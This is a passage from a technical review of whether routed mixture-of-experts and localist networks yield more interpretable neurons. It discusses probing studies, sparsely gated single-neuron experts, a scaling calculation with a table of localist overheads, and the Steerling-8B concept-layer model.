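The theorem about mixtures is no reason to expect routed layers to be inefficient, because a statistical mixture averages its components' probabilities, while a routed layer adds vectors from several experts. If the router chooses 8 of 256 experts, there are about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so the routing code is not one-hot. Choosing one expert per token would make the code one-hot within a layer, but two such layers would still have 65,536 combinations. In the last layer, apart from a rescaling step, adding the experts' vectors multiplies their contributions to the probabilities, as in a product of experts.

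An expert usually contains many neurons, so routing doesn't guarantee localist features. Herbst and colleagues cite 2025 toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, in which superposition decreased as the router chose a smaller share of the experts. To check this in real models, Herbst's team tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes that could read only a few neurons, sometimes only one.

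Single neurons in experts usually identified a concept better than single neurons in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 6%), than in models that use a larger share, such as Mixtral-8x7B (25%). OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, also did better than the dense OLMo model with seven billion.

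This test favours routed models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so a model with many experts had more chances of a good match. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. A successful probe shows that a neuron detects a concept well, but that neuron may also respond to other concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues for the opposite view, that the active units in routed models remain polysemantic. The most cautious reading is that routing makes some concepts easier to find without making every neuron localist.

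Whole experts may be easier to interpret than their individual neurons. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts and found that many perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects or in particular tokens.

In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reduced each expert to a single neuron. The router selects eight neurons at a time from a very large pool, and several selections run in parallel. To choose among a million neurons, it computes only two lists of 1,000 scores and looks for the best pairs. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters were active for each token.

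These models predicted text better than dense ones trained with the same amount of computation, in tests of models with up to four billion parameters. A very wide, sparsely active layer can therefore require no extra computation, although it uses more memory. But Schug examined interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and mostly studied groups of active neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that individual neurons stand for single concepts.

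### How the price grows with size

None of these measurements looks exponential. Korznikov and colleagues found a power law, and the other results are factors measured at particular sizes. But none of the experiments varied the number of independent parts in the data, which drives the exponential growth in the theorem about mixtures.

A calculation based on Adler and Shavit's limit suggests that the extra resources needed to train a localist network grow polynomially, but that small models lead to underestimates. Suppose a dense layer with m × m weights computes as many concepts as the limit allows, about m²/log₂ m, and each concept depends on two others. A localist layer then needs one unit per concept, each with two weights and a constant.

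| Width of dense layer | Dense weights | Localist units | Non-zero localist parameters | Localist matrix, including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65,536 | 8,192 | 24,576 | 67 million |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 105,000 | 315,000 | 11 billion |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 1.4 million | 4.2 million | 2 trillion |

In this idealised case, the localist layer needs no more non-zero parameters than the dense layer, but it needs 32 times as many units at a width of 256 and 341 times as many at a width of 4,096. If a processor also has to multiply by the zeros, the localist layer takes about 1,000 times as much computation at the smaller width and more than 100,000 times as much at the larger. These numbers ignore constant factors and assume that the dense layer reaches the limit. They suggest why a localist network can need few non-zero parameters but a great deal of computation on current hardware,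 as Gao and colleagues found.

Children's stories also contain far fewer rare concepts than the text that large language models learn from, so 8,192 neurons per layer may cover a much larger share of the concepts a small model needs. Softmax linear units are one method that worked less well at scale. They raised the share of interpretable neurons by about 25 percentage points in models with up to 40 layers, but by only nine points in the 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which evaluators can't recognise in a minute or two.

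The best evidence that the overhead stays small at scale comes from a model with only one localist layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with a layer of labelled concepts just before the output and a separate channel for information that the labels don't cover. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's eight billion parameters, and this share would shrink in a larger model. In tests over a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the layer shifted the exponents that describe how models scale by a small, fixed amount. The effect of such a shift grows with computing power, but slowly. A shift of 0.01, for instance, would change the result by only about 7% over that range. The layers below the concept layer are ordinary transformer layers, so these results don't establish how much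 overhead a fully localist network would have.
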